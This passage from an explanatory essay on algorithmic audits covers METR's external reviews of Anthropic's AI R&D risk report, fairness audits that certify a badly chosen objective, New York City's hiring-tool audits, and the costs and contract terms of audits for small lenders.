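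METR had much more access for its next reviews, in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers could check less of the reasoning this time. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers advance faster. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

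Reviewers can also help readers by showing how an assessment changed. METR (2026) published both its original review of an earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026, and an updated version, and explained the differences.

### Audits of the wrong objective

A system that nobody should have built can still pass a fairness audit. The lender could train a model to find the applicants who will pay the most in late fees, and the model might be equally accurate for women and men. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen its objective can certify an unequal policy "with impressive technical documentation". They call one result *bias laundering*, in which a political choice becomes a technical target, passes an audit, and is then presented to the public with the audit's authority.

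They also want audits to establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits from it, who suffers from its errors, and who can contest a decision. Their main example is the US health algorithm that predicted medical costs instead of need. They present 46.5%, the share of Black patients in a simulated selection, as the result of choosing a better target. The models that the original researchers retrained are a better guide to the effect of changing the target. Those models showed a smaller effect, though still a large one.

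Their questions would have shown that the choice of costs needed to be justified. However, an auditor can't derive a pass mark for a question such as who should control a system. The auditor can document the answer, but customers, courts or legislators have to decide whether it is acceptable.

Diakopoulos similarly argues that any audit produces information that someone else has to understand and act on. According to Wright and colleagues, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law doesn't normally see New York City's audits. The students often failed to find an audit report after clicking through 19 pages on average, and none of the reports explained enough to help a candidate decide whether to apply.

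### The case for limited audits, and what they cost

Unlike a deeper investigation, a narrow, standard audit lets outsiders compare companies and follow changes over time, provided every company reports the same figure in the same way. Gerchick and colleagues could expose the weaknesses of New York's audits only because the law had forced employers to publish something. They recommend keeping the audits but improving the rules, including by adding a public register, a standard format and a ban on overwriting old results. A detailed common procedure would also leave auditors less room for convenient choices. Lam and colleagues (2024) developed one for Local Law 144 in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*.

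Financial audits are limited too, but investors generally know that an accountant who approves a company's accounts isn't certifying that its products are good. The New York audits would mislead fewer people if each one stated prominently that it compares selection rates, covers only sex and race, and doesn't determine whether the tool discriminates.

The costs are hardest on small firms, because much of the work is no smaller for them. The interviews about the housing tool alone took 7 to 14 hours, before anyone could examine data or code. The experts Kim and colleagues interviewed suggested concentrating on high-risk uses, asking people fewer questions about stages they hadn't worked on, and replacing some interviews with emails. Kim and colleagues would spend limited money on an early review, before a company has worked for years on a bad idea.

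Small firms also lack data. The lender needs about 2,600 loans to women to test its 3-point claim. A small lender that makes 300 such loans a year would need nearly nine years to collect that many, and the oldest loans would no longer represent its applicants. It could combine its data with data from other lenders that use the same model, provided the audit reports how much came from each. It would still have to test its own refusal threshold and how its staff use the model's output.

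A regulator that counts only failures can raise overall costs. Suppose a model's error rate has risen to 10%, while loan officers make mistakes in 7% of cases. Handing the work to officers prevents three errors per 100 applications, so it improves the lender's record. But if the officers' extra time on those 100 applications costs as much as five errors, the change does more harm than good. deVadoss therefore recommends that regulators also count the cost of the human alternative.

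If the lender hires an auditor voluntarily, how far the result can be trusted will depend largely on the contract. The contract should fix the measure and the limit before testing begins, let the auditor choose the test cases from the lender's full records, and require the lender to publish the result even if the model fails.
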